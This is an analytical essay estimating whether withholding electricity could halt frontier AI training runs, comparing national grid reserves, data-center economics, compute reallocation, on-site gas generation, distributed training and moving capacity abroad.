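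However, NERC's demand forecast looks more accurate than the critique suggests. FERC expects this winter's national peak to be 2.6% higher than last winter's, and 15 old coal plants whose retirement was delayed are helping to meet it. Ten years of growth at that rate would raise peak demand by 29%, somewhat more than the 24% NERC forecasts.

### Reserves in the regions

Reserves vary within a country in ways that national totals don't show. The clearest shortage is in PJM, the largest US grid operator, which holds an auction each year to buy dependable capacity in advance. The auction for 2027–28 fell about 6.6 GW short of what PJM wanted, leaving a reserve margin of 14.8% against a target of 20%. The next one fell 6.8 GW short, EconoTimes reports. A single 4 GW training run would have increased that shortfall by more than half.

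PJM has about 182 GW of operational capacity for the coming winter, to serve an expected peak of 147.5 GW and exports of about 3.2 GW (PJM 2026). That leaves a margin of about 32 GW, but in Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, about 46 GW of PJM's plants were out of service at once. Losing that much in the coming winter would leave 136 GW, which is 11 GW below the expected peak even if exports stopped. PJM has also relied more on customers it pays to cut their use on request, calling on them 15 times in 2025 and 2026, compared with 8 times in the previous eight years.

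Pennsylvania's utility regulator commissioned a study of how bad this could get. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, describes the study's worst case for 2030, in which PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year. Like most US operators, PJM plans for one such day in ten years, so this would be about 130 times worse than its standard. The measure counts a day even if the shortage lasts an hour and affects one part of the territory. Growth on that scale comes mainly from data centers. PJM's forecast for the winter peak has risen only 7.5 GW since 2022, about half of what one run at the top of the 2030 range would draw.

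Other regions have more spare capacity for now. MISO's auction for summer 2025 ended with a margin of 9.8%, against a target of 7.9%. (MISO and PJM count capacity differently, so their percentages aren't comparable.) In the northeastern US and eastern Canada, planners expected 15.5 to 25.2 GW beyond required reserves last winter, on a peak of 113 GW, according to Certrec's *NPCC Reliability Assessment Projects Sufficient Electricity Supply to Meet Winter Demand*. One 16 GW training run could have used all of that spare capacity in the tightest week.

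New York's grid operator forecasts that the state will exhaust its reserve and face a deficit of about 225 MW in 2033 and 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). Both deficits are small compared with the power demand of a frontier training run. A lab that added 4 GW of demand in New York would bring the shortage forward by years.

### Why a tight grid still has idle power

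A reserve margin measures spare capacity in the few hours of the year when demand is highest. Grid companies build enough capacity for the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. A new customer that could avoid drawing power in those hours would need few or no new power plants.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University measured how much room this leaves in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took nine years of hourly demand in 22 areas that together cover about 95% of the US peak. To each area they added a constant new load, and wherever the total would have exceeded the area's existing seasonal peak, they assumed the new load would cut back by the difference. They then asked how large the new load could be before the cuts became too frequent. If x is the new load and P the existing peak, the limit is:

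sum over all hours of max(0, demand + x − P) ≤ 0.25% × 8,760 hours × x

This limit is equivalent to shutting the new load off completely for 22 hours a year. Under it, the 22 areas could take a total of 76 GW of new load. They could take 98 GW if the new load gave up twice as much energy, and 126 GW if it gave up 1% of its energy.

The cuts would fall in about 85 hours of the year on average, and few would require a complete shutdown. A typical cut would last under two hours. At that rate, a 200-day training run would lose the equivalent of about 12 hours of computing.

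The study shows how much energy and capacity the system has, but Norris and colleagues did not model transmission limits, so a region may have idle plants and still be unable to get their power to a particular site. This is a problem in PJM, where congested lines make it hard to bring power into parts of Maryland and Virginia. The study also assumes the grid can always serve a load as large as its past peak, which may be optimistic as older plants break down more often.

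All new flexible customers would share the 76 GW, which is spread over 22 areas. One training run would use little of it, but US AI data centers may need more than 50 GW in total by 2030, and if they all relied on these idle hours, they would use most of it.

Colangelo and colleagues have since tested whether data centers can cut back on request. In a 2025 field test in Phoenix, they used software to slow or pause lower-priority jobs on a cluster of 256 chips. This cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours, while the more important jobs kept to their agreed performance. The cluster was tiny compared with a frontier one, and the cut was smaller than Norris and colleagues would sometimes require, but a site can make up the difference with batteries or backup generators.

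Grid operators have started to plan on large customers drawing less power in emergencies. ERCOT, the Texas operator, assumes that its new rules for curtailing these customers in emergencies will reduce growth in peak demand by 84%, according to Brooks and colleagues. PJM has federal authority to order data centers onto their backup generators as a last resort but has never used it.

A general shortage is therefore even less effective against a flexible lab, which could keep training except in the hours when supply is tightest. To deny it power in ordinary hours too, the government would have to remove far more capacity than the reserve margin.

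### China

China's grid is about three times the size of the American one and growing much faster. It had about 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025. It added about 540 GW of that during the year, or 16 GW every 11 days. Demand passed 1,500 GW for the first time in July 2025.

Most of China's 2025 additions also depend on the weather, with about 315 GW of solar and about 120 GW of wind. But China also opened more than 80 GW of coal and gas plants. Even if counted at 75% of their rated capacity, as PJM counts its better gas plants, these alone would provide over 60 GW of dependable capacity, more than twice as much as the whole US plan for 2026.

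China's reserve is harder to state because the country doesn't publish a national margin comparable to NERC's. Excluding wind and solar, it has roughly 2,000 GW of thermal, hydroelectric and nuclear plants, about a third more than its peak demand, but not all of that is available at once. In the summer of 2022, a drought emptied reservoirs in Sichuan, a province that depends on hydropower, and the authorities ordered factories there to close. A province can run short even when the country as a whole has spare capacity.

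China uses its grid more evenly than the United States does, because industry takes a larger share of the electricity. Average demand is nearly 80% of the peak, against two-thirds in the US. Even so, China's coal plants run only about half the time. A government that wanted to supply electricity for one training run, or for several, could do so easily.

### Smaller hosts

A run of this size would be a major event for most other countries. France has about 160 GW of capacity and a winter peak of nearly 90 GW. Because many French homes have electric heating, each one-degree Celsius drop in winter temperature adds about 2.4 GW to demand. A 4 GW run would therefore add as much demand as a temperature drop of less than two degrees, but for months.

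France is nonetheless among the better-placed hosts in Europe. It generates more electricity than it uses, mostly from nuclear plants, and its net exports in both 2024 and 2025 were about 90 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of about 10 GW. It could supply a 4 GW run by exporting less, though its neighbors would then have less French electricity to import. Its net exports are too small to cover a 16 GW run.

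The United Kingdom has less to spare. It has about 105 GW of capacity, much of it wind, and demand peaks near 48 GW. For the winter of 2025–26, the grid operator expected a margin of 6.1 GW after allowing for breakdowns. A training run drawing 4 GW would have used about two-thirds of that margin, and one drawing 16 GW would have needed new plants or many more imports.

The proportions are larger still in the United Arab Emirates, which has about 50 GW of capacity and a summer peak of perhaps 30 GW (an estimate, because the emirates have several separate utilities). In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full size, the campus would need nearly as much power as the country's only nuclear plant can produce. That plant, Barakah, supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity.

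### One run beside five national grids

The table compares a 4 GW run and a 16 GW run with each country's totals. All figures are for generating capacity, not corrected for dependability. Additions are for 2025 in the United States and China and for a typical recent year elsewhere. The numbers for the three smaller countries are rounded, and the UAE's are the least certain. Each pair of shares lists the 4 GW run first.

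| Country | Capacity | Share of capacity | Peak demand | Share of peak | Added in a year | Share of additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 3,890 GW | 0.1% / 0.4% | 1,508 GW | 0.3% / 1.1% | 540 GW | 0.7% / 3% |
| United States | 1,300 GW | 0.3% / 1.2% | 759 GW | 0.5% / 2.1% | 53 GW | 8% / 30% |
| France | 160 GW | 2.5% / 10% | 88 GW | 5% / 18% | 7 GW | 57% / 230% |
| United Kingdom | 105 GW | 4% / 15% | 48 GW | 8% / 33% | 5 GW | 80% / 320% |
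| UAE | 50 GW | 8% / 32% | 30 GW | 13% / 53% | 2 GW | 200% / 800% |

In China, either run would be negligible on every measure. In the United States, a 16 GW run would be negligible beside total capacity and peak demand, but it would equal 30% of the capacity developers added in 2025 and nearly two-thirds of the 25 GW of dependable capacity planned for 2026. If it connected in PJM, it would equal 11% of the winter peak in a region that already can't buy all the capacity it wants. Because a very large US run would have to connect to a regional grid, utilities, state regulators and grid operators can delay it without federal action.

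In France and Britain, a 4 GW training run is a large industrial project that ministers would want to approve, and a 16 GW run would require a national building program. No lab could assemble that much power there, or in the UAE, without the state's help. These governments would hardly need to withhold electricity, because they could decline to build the capacity.

In the United States, by contrast, one run needs such a small share of the country's total power that the government could not starve it through a general electricity shortage without first hurting nearly everyone else.

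## If power ran short, would frontier training be what stopped?

Frontier training would probably continue unless the shortage was enormous or the government aimed it at AI. When electricity runs short, prices rise, and the customers who give it up first are mostly those who earn least from it. AI data centers earn more from electricity than almost any other large user. A lab that lost power could also drop plenty of other work before its largest training run.

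### What AI earns from a megawatt-hour

OpenAI's rental bill gives a fair idea of what a data center can earn. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If the fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 1.1 GW, so the data centers' owners took in some $14 billion per GW of IT power, or about $11 billion per GW of facility power. At least one newer contract has a higher rate. According to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*, Anthropic has agreed to pay the data center company Nscale roughly $45 billion over six years for about 460 MW in West Virginia, which works out to $16 billion a year per GW.

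Even at a cautious $10 billion, a gigawatt that runs all year earns:

$10 billion ÷ 8.76 million megawatt-hours ≈ $1,140 per megawatt-hour (MWh)

Real sites use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, so they earn more than this per MWh used, about $1,630 at 70% utilization. By Ostrovsky's figures, the average US retail price of electricity has stayed between roughly $150 and $200 per MWh since 2000, adjusted for inflation. Large industrial customers usually pay less.

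Few other industries could pay as much for power as AI data centers. An aluminum smelter needs about 14 MWh to make a tonne of metal. Even if the metal sells for $3,500 a tonne, the smelter takes in only $250 per MWh, and it has to pay for ore and labor out of that. If power prices rose, it would shut down long before a data center did.

The labs that rent the computing can afford these rates because they earn a lot from it. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*). If those forecasts are right, OpenAI had nearly 4 GW in August and earned a little over $10 billion a year per GW. Anthropic seems to earn more per GW. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the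 second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The investment firm 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic averages 2 GW of IT power this year, which would put its revenue at about $23 billion a year per GW. That figure is too high if Anthropic's computing capacity has grown faster than the firm assumes.

### Electricity is a small part of the bill

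A site with 1 GW of facility power running at 70% uses about 6.1 million MWh a year. At $100 to $200 per MWh, this electricity costs $0.6 to $1.2 billion, or 5–11% of the $11 billion the site earns in rent.

Construction costs lead to a similar answer. EPRI estimates that $371 billion buys about 10 GW of AI capacity, with half the money going to chips. Spread over five years, that is $7.4 billion a year per GW. Electricity makes up 8–14% of the combined cost of construction and power, and counting interest and staff would lower that share.

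A large rise in electricity prices makes only a modest difference to the cost of computing, and labs have already absorbed a bigger increase. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Both labs kept signing contracts despite the rise. For a data center earning $11 billion per GW, a 30% rise in rent is as large as adding about $540 per MWh to its electricity price, or three to six times what electricity costs now.

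They've also kept building while electricity became more expensive. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Anthropic has even promised to cover the price increases its data centers cause for consumers.

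AI developers could also outbid many other users for power. US AI data centers have perhaps 20 to 34 GW of facility power, while national peak demand is 759 GW. If everyone else used 5% less at the peak, that would free about 36 GW, enough for the whole AI sector.

Paying more does not protect a data center in every hour. In the worst shortages, wholesale prices in Texas can reach a legal cap of $5,000 per MWh, well above what most data centers earn per MWh, so a site that pays the market price would save money by pausing. But such prices rarely last more than a few hours, and a training run can save its progress and resume. Many sites also buy power years ahead. Some of Anthropic's power terms run for 20 years, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

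Most households pay a set rate for power instead of bidding for it, and they lose supply only when utilities black out neighborhood lines. The largest data centers usually connect directly to the high-voltage network, so those blackouts tend to miss them. A government that created a general shortage would affect factories and homes before it affected the labs.

### Rules that put large users first in line for cuts

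Governments can change that order, as the emergency rules in Texas and PJM do. Skinner reports that grid operators elsewhere can ask the Department of Energy for authority like PJM's.

But emergencies are short, and data centers with backup generators can keep running through them. Even a site without generators that lost power for 24 hours would lose only 1% of a 100-day training run. To stop a run, a government would need a rule that cut power for months, which would be targeted denial rather than a way to manage shortages.

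### How labs divide their computing

If a cut did reach a lab, the effect on its largest training run would depend on how much power the lab was using for other work. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that training, experiments and inference each take about a third of AI power. The split varies by company, and inference's share seems to be growing.

EPRI cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. The research figure spreads some costs over several years, so the true amount is unclear. By 2025, inference took about half of OpenAI's computing, while research and training still took most of Anthropic's compute budget. 22V Research assumes that Anthropic will sell half of its capacity to customers in 2026.

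Inference takes a larger share across the whole industry. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts it at about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from a third in 2023. Activant is an investor, and its total includes many companies that never train a frontier model. Older disclosures show a similar split. Google used about 60% of its machine-learning energy for inference in the three years before 2022, and Facebook used 70% of its AI power for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments.

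Final training runs use a small part of a lab's computing over a year. If they take less than a quarter of research and development computing, and research and development takes half of the lab's computing, they use less than an eighth of the total. Their share is higher during a run, at a quarter to a third under Nesov's assumption.

### How large a cut would reach the biggest run

Suppose a lab has total power A and its largest run needs r. If the lab can move power freely between jobs, it can keep the run going as long as the power left after the cut is at least r. The run loses power only when the cut, as a share of the total, exceeds:

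1 − r/A

A lab with 5 GW of power and a training run that uses 1 GW could lose 80% of its power before it had to slow the run. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Case | Total power | Power for the largest runs | Cut needed to reach a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 300 MW run | 1.9 GW | 0.3 GW | 84% |
| A lab with one 1 GW run | 5 GW | 1 GW | 80% |
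| A lab that commits a third of its power to one run | 12 GW | 4 GW | 67% |
| One 4 GW run in a national total | 50 GW | 4 GW | 92% |
| Five 4 GW runs in a national total | 50 GW | 20 GW | 60% |

Five runs would need 20 GW, exactly what a 60% cut would leave. Any deeper cut would leave at least one short of power, but one run could continue until the cut passed 92%.

The two national cases treat all AI power as a single pool, but the five leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Other companies used the rest for purposes such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. If the five labs split 25 GW of the 50 GW equally, each would have 5 GW, and a cut of more than 20% would leave each with too little for a 4 GW run. But a lab is unlikely to commit four-fifths of its power to one run, and one that did could try to rent computing from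 companies that earn less from theirs. Epoch AI also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's computing, which would make the single-pool assumption more accurate.

### Can a lab really move its power?

The formula assumes that a lab can switch any of its computing to the training run, and the hardware often allows this. Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips both to train its Claude models and to serve them to customers. Forlini reports that the company has also spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several clouds.

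A frontier training run is harder to move than many small jobs. Its chips must constantly exchange results, so the run needs large groups of chips, ideally all of one type, on fast networks. Inference doesn't need such large groups, and a lab may serve customers from many smaller sites that would be of little use for training. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, so distance alone does not rule out combining sites. But longer distances slow the exchange of results, and the links need extensive fiber-optic cable.

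Labs also don't control all the computing that runs their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to some of these models from their own data centers, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to reassign that capacity to research. Such capacity made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing in 2025.

A variant of the formula takes account of these limits. Let M be the power used by other work that the lab could replace with the training run, and suppose the cut hits every site equally. After losing a share c of its power, the lab has (1 − c)(r + M) available for the run. It can keep the run at full strength until the cut exceeds:

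1 − r/(r + M)

For the lab with a 1 GW run and 4 GW of other work, the threshold is 80% if it can move all of the other work. If it can move only half, M is 2 GW and the threshold falls to 67%. If it can move only a quarter, the threshold is 50%. The threshold reaches zero only if the lab can't move anything, which seems unlikely when the run shares a large site with other jobs.

Renting adds a different risk, because the owner of a data center may want the power too. Anthropic's main suppliers also compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX disclosed in a May filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing at its two Colossus sites, and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 at the time. In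 a shortage it could reclaim the capacity, so Anthropic might lose much more than the average cut while a rival lost nothing.

### What it costs to put training first

Labs already work with less computing than they could use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the industry wasn't buying enough to meet demand. How labs have behaved since then gives some idea of what they would do in a power shortage.

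Labs can respond to a shortage by paying more. Sacra reports that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing. SpaceX kept its own frontier run going while it rented out other capacity. But labs don't always put training ahead of customers. In March 2025, OpenAI moved computing from research to a new image generator that had drawn more users than it could serve.

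Turning customers away to free power for training would be expensive. If Anthropic does use half of 2 GW to serve customers, that 1 GW of inference earned it about $46 billion a year at the second-quarter rate. Using it for a 100-day training run instead would cost nearly $13 billion in sales. Customers who left might not come back. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time, while the company's computing bills are fixed.

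Anthropic could bear this for a while. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing spending, its revenue could fall by about 40% and still cover its computing. It also has about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Publications*. With no revenue, the cash would pay for more than three years of computing at that rate, or about 15 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. Both periods are longer than a frontier training run.

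Lost sales would threaten a lab's next few training runs much more than its current one. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Without growing revenue, the company couldn't pay for most of the data centers it has ordered. A smaller or more indebted lab would be affected sooner.

A sensible lab also might not put its largest training run ahead of all its other work. EPRI cites a theoretical analysis by Erdil (2024), which concludes that a developer should devote roughly similar amounts of computing to training and inference, because more of one makes the other more valuable. A lab that followed this rule would respond to a cut by shrinking both. The threshold is best understood as the largest cut a determined lab could absorb, and a lab concerned about profit might slow its training well before that.

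### Training longer on less power

A power shortage can slow a training run without stopping it, because the lab can train for longer at lower power. It can use fewer chips or run all of them more slowly, and slower chips usually perform more operations per joule.

A simple model shows how progress in chips and methods sets the maximum useful length of a run. Suppose a lab wants to finish on a certain date, and that for each year it waits to start, better chips and methods multiply what it gets from a month of training by e^g. (Here e is about 2.718, and g measures the speed of improvement.) A run that lasts T years has to start T years earlier with older technology, so what it achieves is proportional to:

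T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T equals 1/g. Epoch AI's limit of about nine months corresponds to a g of 1.33, or about a 3.8-fold improvement a year. The older limit of 14 to 15 months corresponds to about a 2.3-fold improvement a year.

Today's frontier runs often last around 100 days, so labs have plenty of room to extend them and use less power at a time. A lab could spread a 100-day run on 1 GW over nine months and need only about 370 MW. If it had 5 GW in total, it could then lose 93% of its power, rather than 80%, before it had to cut the run's total computation. By 2030 there may be less room to extend runs, because EPRI expects them to last about 200 days. Extending a 200-day run on 4 GW to nine months would reduce the power it needs to about 3 GW. With five such runs and 50 GW in total, the share of power that labs could lose before cutting the runs would rise from 60% to 70%.

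The limit isn't strict, either. In this model, a run twice as long as the best length still achieves 74% as much. A shortage could also raise the limit. Estimates of g can include the growth of labs' clusters as well as better technology, so if a state stopped the clusters from growing, labs would gain less by waiting. If g fell by half, for example, the best length would double from nine months to 18.

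Competition may matter more than any of this. A lab that takes nine months to train a model its rival trains in three could lose most of its customers before it finishes. If the shortage affected every lab in the country equally, they would face less pressure from each other, but labs abroad would still be training at full speed.

### Experiments could run out long before the final run

A lab might continue its final run by giving up the experiments that would lead to the next one. Suppose the same 5 GW lab uses 2.5 GW to serve customers, 1 GW for the final run and 1.5 GW for experiments. If it protects customer service and the final run, a 15% cut in its power halves the power for experiments, and a 30% cut ends them. If it gave up everything except the final run, it could lose 80% of its power before having to slow that run.

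If the lab instead spread a 30% cut evenly, it would have 1.75 GW for customers and 1.05 GW for experiments. The final run would drop to 0.7 GW and take 143 days instead of 100. Many labs would probably choose something like this, since they need current revenue as well as research to improve their methods. A state could therefore remove a large part of a lab's research, and perhaps slow its progress, with a cut far too small to stop a frontier run.

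However, experiments are also the easiest work to save. Most are much smaller than the final run, so a lab can place them at scattered sites that would be useless for frontier training. It can also pause them when electricity is scarce and resume at night. Some later stages of training are similarly flexible. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing those answers is inference, so the lab can do it on chips that would otherwise serve customers.

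## How quickly could labs replace the power they were denied?

A lab that lost power would ration what it had left and start looking for more. Whatever it found would reduce the effect of the denial:

net denial after t years = power withheld − power replaced by year t

If a government withholds 10 GW and labs replace 3 GW a year, the net denial falls to 7 GW after one year and 1 GW after three. Power counts as replacement only if labs would not have added it anyway. If a lab already planned to install 2 GW of gas turbines next year, those turbines don't replace a grid connection it has lost.

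Labs can get extra power by generating it themselves, by spreading their computing over many smaller sites, or by moving it abroad.

### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

In 2025 every large AI cluster except xAI's ran on grid power, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. When xAI's first Colossus site opened in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines there instead of waiting for a bigger connection. The company finished the data center in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years, by Epoch AI's estimate.

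Many developers now also plan to generate their own power. Michael Thomas runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects through permits and satellite images. His *Bypassing the Grid* counted 59 US data centers that together planned about 90 GW of their own generation as of June 2026. Only about 2 GW was running, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites, and about 1 GW more was under construction. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, developers built those 2 GW in 18 months, or about 1.3 GW a year.

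The pace then picked up sharply. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own*, reported in October that running capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That implies nearly 4 GW running and a little over 4 GW under construction. He had forecast 2.8 to 3.2 GW running by the end of the year. Cleanview's list of plants also grew in those months, so some of the increase may come from better counting.

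Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants, reported a much higher count, with 16.9 GW of gas plants under construction in August to supply US data centers directly. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double in six months* (Martos) put the total in development at 189 GW. The two trackers may include different plants or date the start of construction differently.

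Developers can build this fast because they avoid the large, efficient gas turbines that utilities prefer, which are nearly sold out. Manufacturers have quoted waits of five to seven years for them, according to the American Public Power Association. Data centers have turned instead to smaller turbines derived from jet engines, generators on truck trailers, piston engines, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. Thomas finds that Caterpillar has the largest share of the market, at 33%, and the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy has 14%.

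These substitutes are becoming scarce too. *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists piston engines alongside turbines among the most constrained equipment. But manufacturers have responded faster than many expected. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) write in *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that getting around the shortage of large turbines proved far easier than many had feared.

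Forecasts differ widely. In June, Thomas expected between 5 and 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects ran late. The 5 GW figure now looks too low. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think US data centers could have more than 40 GW of their own generating capacity by 2028, and that the market for the equipment will pass 50 GW a year by 2029. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis was tracking 75 GW of firm orders in September. SemiAnalysis sells its energy forecasts to investors and equipment makers, but firm orders are better evidence than announcements.

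Most announced plants will probably never run, since developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000 to connect to US grids. If the same share of Martos's 189 GW drops out, 53 GW remains. A ceiling of about 50 GW by 2030 therefore seems reasonable, with a range of 30 to 75 GW. This ceiling covers all US data centers, not just those of the frontier labs.

To stop labs from generating their own power, a state would have to control the fuel, the air permits or the machines. Fuel is probably the easiest. A gigawatt of small turbines burns roughly 230 million cubic feet of gas a day, only about a quarter of a percent of US consumption, but supplying that much gas requires a substantial pipeline that a developer can't hide. New Mexico blocked a pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, and Thomas expects the site to miss its 2027 opening as a result.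 In New Jersey, a supplier to Microsoft has struggled to get an air permit for 400 MW of gas generation. Seven of the nine batches of computing it owes Microsoft depend on that plant.

State agencies hold both of these powers, but some don't want to use them. Five states have 83% of the announced capacity, with Texas well ahead, and Thomas attributes this partly to rules that favor quick development. To close this route, the federal government would have to override those states. It could also restrict sales of engines and turbines, but data centers now use so many kinds that controlling the three leading turbine makers would not be enough.

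### What own generation costs

Martos estimates that all 378 GW of gas plants in development in the US, including those for the grid, would cost at least $647 billion, or about $1.7 billion per GW. A site that can't rely on the grid needs spare machines to cover repairs and breakdowns. With 30% extra capacity, each GW the site can count on costs about $2.2 billion. Spread over 5 to 10 years at 70% utilization, that comes to $36 to $73 per MWh. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel for a small turbine adds about $40. Interest and maintenance bring the total to perhaps $90 to $130 per MWh.

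A large industrial customer on the grid might pay around $80 per MWh. Generating its own power would then cost $10 to $50 more per MWh, or up to $300 million more a year for a 1 GW site. If the site's owner instead waited a year for a grid connection, it would give up roughly $11 billion in revenue, and saving $300 million a year would take more than 30 years to recover that.

Price is therefore almost no obstacle. Reliability is a more serious problem, and most developers who start with their own turbines plan to connect to the grid later.

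### Solar panels and batteries

A site with solar panels and batteries needs no gas pipeline or air permit, but it does need a lot of equipment. US solar farms average about a quarter of their full output, so a steady 1 GW takes at least 4 GW of panels, and more to allow for cloudy weeks. The site also needs around 16 GWh of batteries to get through the night, or 4 GW of four-hour batteries. To supply 10 GW this way, labs would need nearly all the solar capacity that US developers planned for 2026 and well over the planned battery capacity.

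Horton (2026), who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, doubts in *AI is going to run out of power* that the approach works for gigawatt sites. She accepts that manufacturers can supply panels and batteries quickly, and that this equipment could power data centers of about 100 MW. But larger private networks need made-to-order high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to deliver.

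Solar with batteries might suit a lab that splits its computing among sites of about 100 MW, but about 80% of the power that data centers generate for themselves still comes from gas, according to data reported by S&P Global. Solar might add a few gigawatts by 2030, and a state could limit that growth through land-use rules or restrictions on imported equipment.

### Many smaller sites

If a utility refuses a 10 GW connection, a lab can ask 23 utilities and plant owners for about 400 MW each. Epoch AI worked out how to train one model this way. It chose 23 gas plants in the eastern US that stand idle much of the year. Each has 300 to 800 MW to spare, and together they have just over 10 GW. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when demand peaks.

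The sites have to act as one computer. In each training step, a model processes a batch of text and calculates how to adjust its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. In Epoch AI's design, each site has a full copy of the model and calculates an adjustment from its share of the batch. The sites then combine their adjustments and update their copies before the next step.

The plan works only if the sites can exchange results quickly. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Very large batches waste computing, so Epoch limits each batch to 1.1 billion tokens. Training therefore takes about 1.8 million steps, and finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds per step.

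Exchanging results takes up little of that time. Light in optical fiber takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km that link the sites in a ring. The adjustments for all the parameters come to about 1.15 million billion bits, which a connection carrying 6 million billion bits per second can send in about 190 milliseconds:

(0.024 + 0.19) seconds ÷ 4.8 seconds ≈ 4.5%

The exchange would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and less if the sites start sending results before they finish calculating.

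The connection would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but would cost only about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for the switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the data centers, not counting another $150 billion for the racks of chips.

Some of Epoch AI's assumptions are generous. It calculates each plant's spare capacity from its average output over a year, but these plants run when demand on the grid is highest. The data centers would have to cut back or switch to batteries in those hours. Many of the plants also have permits that limit how long they can run each year. Epoch AI thinks these particular plants are unlikely to be ready to supply so much power, and uses them as evidence of what is available nearby.

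Nobody has trained a frontier model across anywhere near 23 distant sites. The closest example Epoch AI cites is Nvidia's training of a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. More sites mean more failures, more permits and more complicated software. Epoch AI expects labs to prefer large single sites, and to use scattered ones only for runs above about 10 GW or when they have no other option. Withholding power could force labs to use scattered sites well before their runs reach that size.

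Small sites help a lab when the government denies power only to AI data centers above a certain size. The moratorium bill in the Senate would cover sites above 20 MW, so a lab that wanted 10 GW would need about 500 sites just below that threshold. Small sites don't help if the government refuses power to AI data centers of every size, since each one still needs a supplier.

Epoch AI's design wouldn't work with 20 MW sites. Each site has room for about 100 of the racks in the example, and their network ports can carry only a quarter of the data that the two links to neighboring sites require. By the same arithmetic, a site would need about 80 MW to keep up, close to the 75 MW threshold in the Texas law. A smaller model or compressed data would lower that minimum, and experiments and inference don't need the fast links at all. Still, a low threshold would be much harder to evade than a high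 one. Epoch AI sees little advantage in using a thousand or more very small sites, except perhaps concealment.

Labs could also take over existing grid connections. Data centers of all kinds, including cryptocurrency mines, had about 64 GW of grid power in the US in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). AI used perhaps 15 to 22 GW at the end of that year, which leaves more than 40 GW for everything else. A lab could lease some of those sites and refit them with better cooling, which would probably take months. Building new sites usually takes one to two years, and requests for connections above 200 MW have taken more than 55 months to process.

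If a government restricts only large sites, labs might get 10 to 20 GW from smaller ones by 2030. To prevent this, the government would have to control who uses the power at every data center above a few tens of megawatts, including those that rent space to others.

### Moving abroad

Going by Epoch AI's worldwide total, 8 to 15 GW of AI capacity was outside the United States at the end of 2025. This had probably grown to 10 to 22 GW by November 2026. Some of it is in China, where American labs can't use it. Epoch AI's satellite tracking covers mostly American sites, so estimates of construction elsewhere are rough. If a quarter to a half of last year's worldwide growth was abroad, foreign capacity is growing by about 3 to 7 GW a year.

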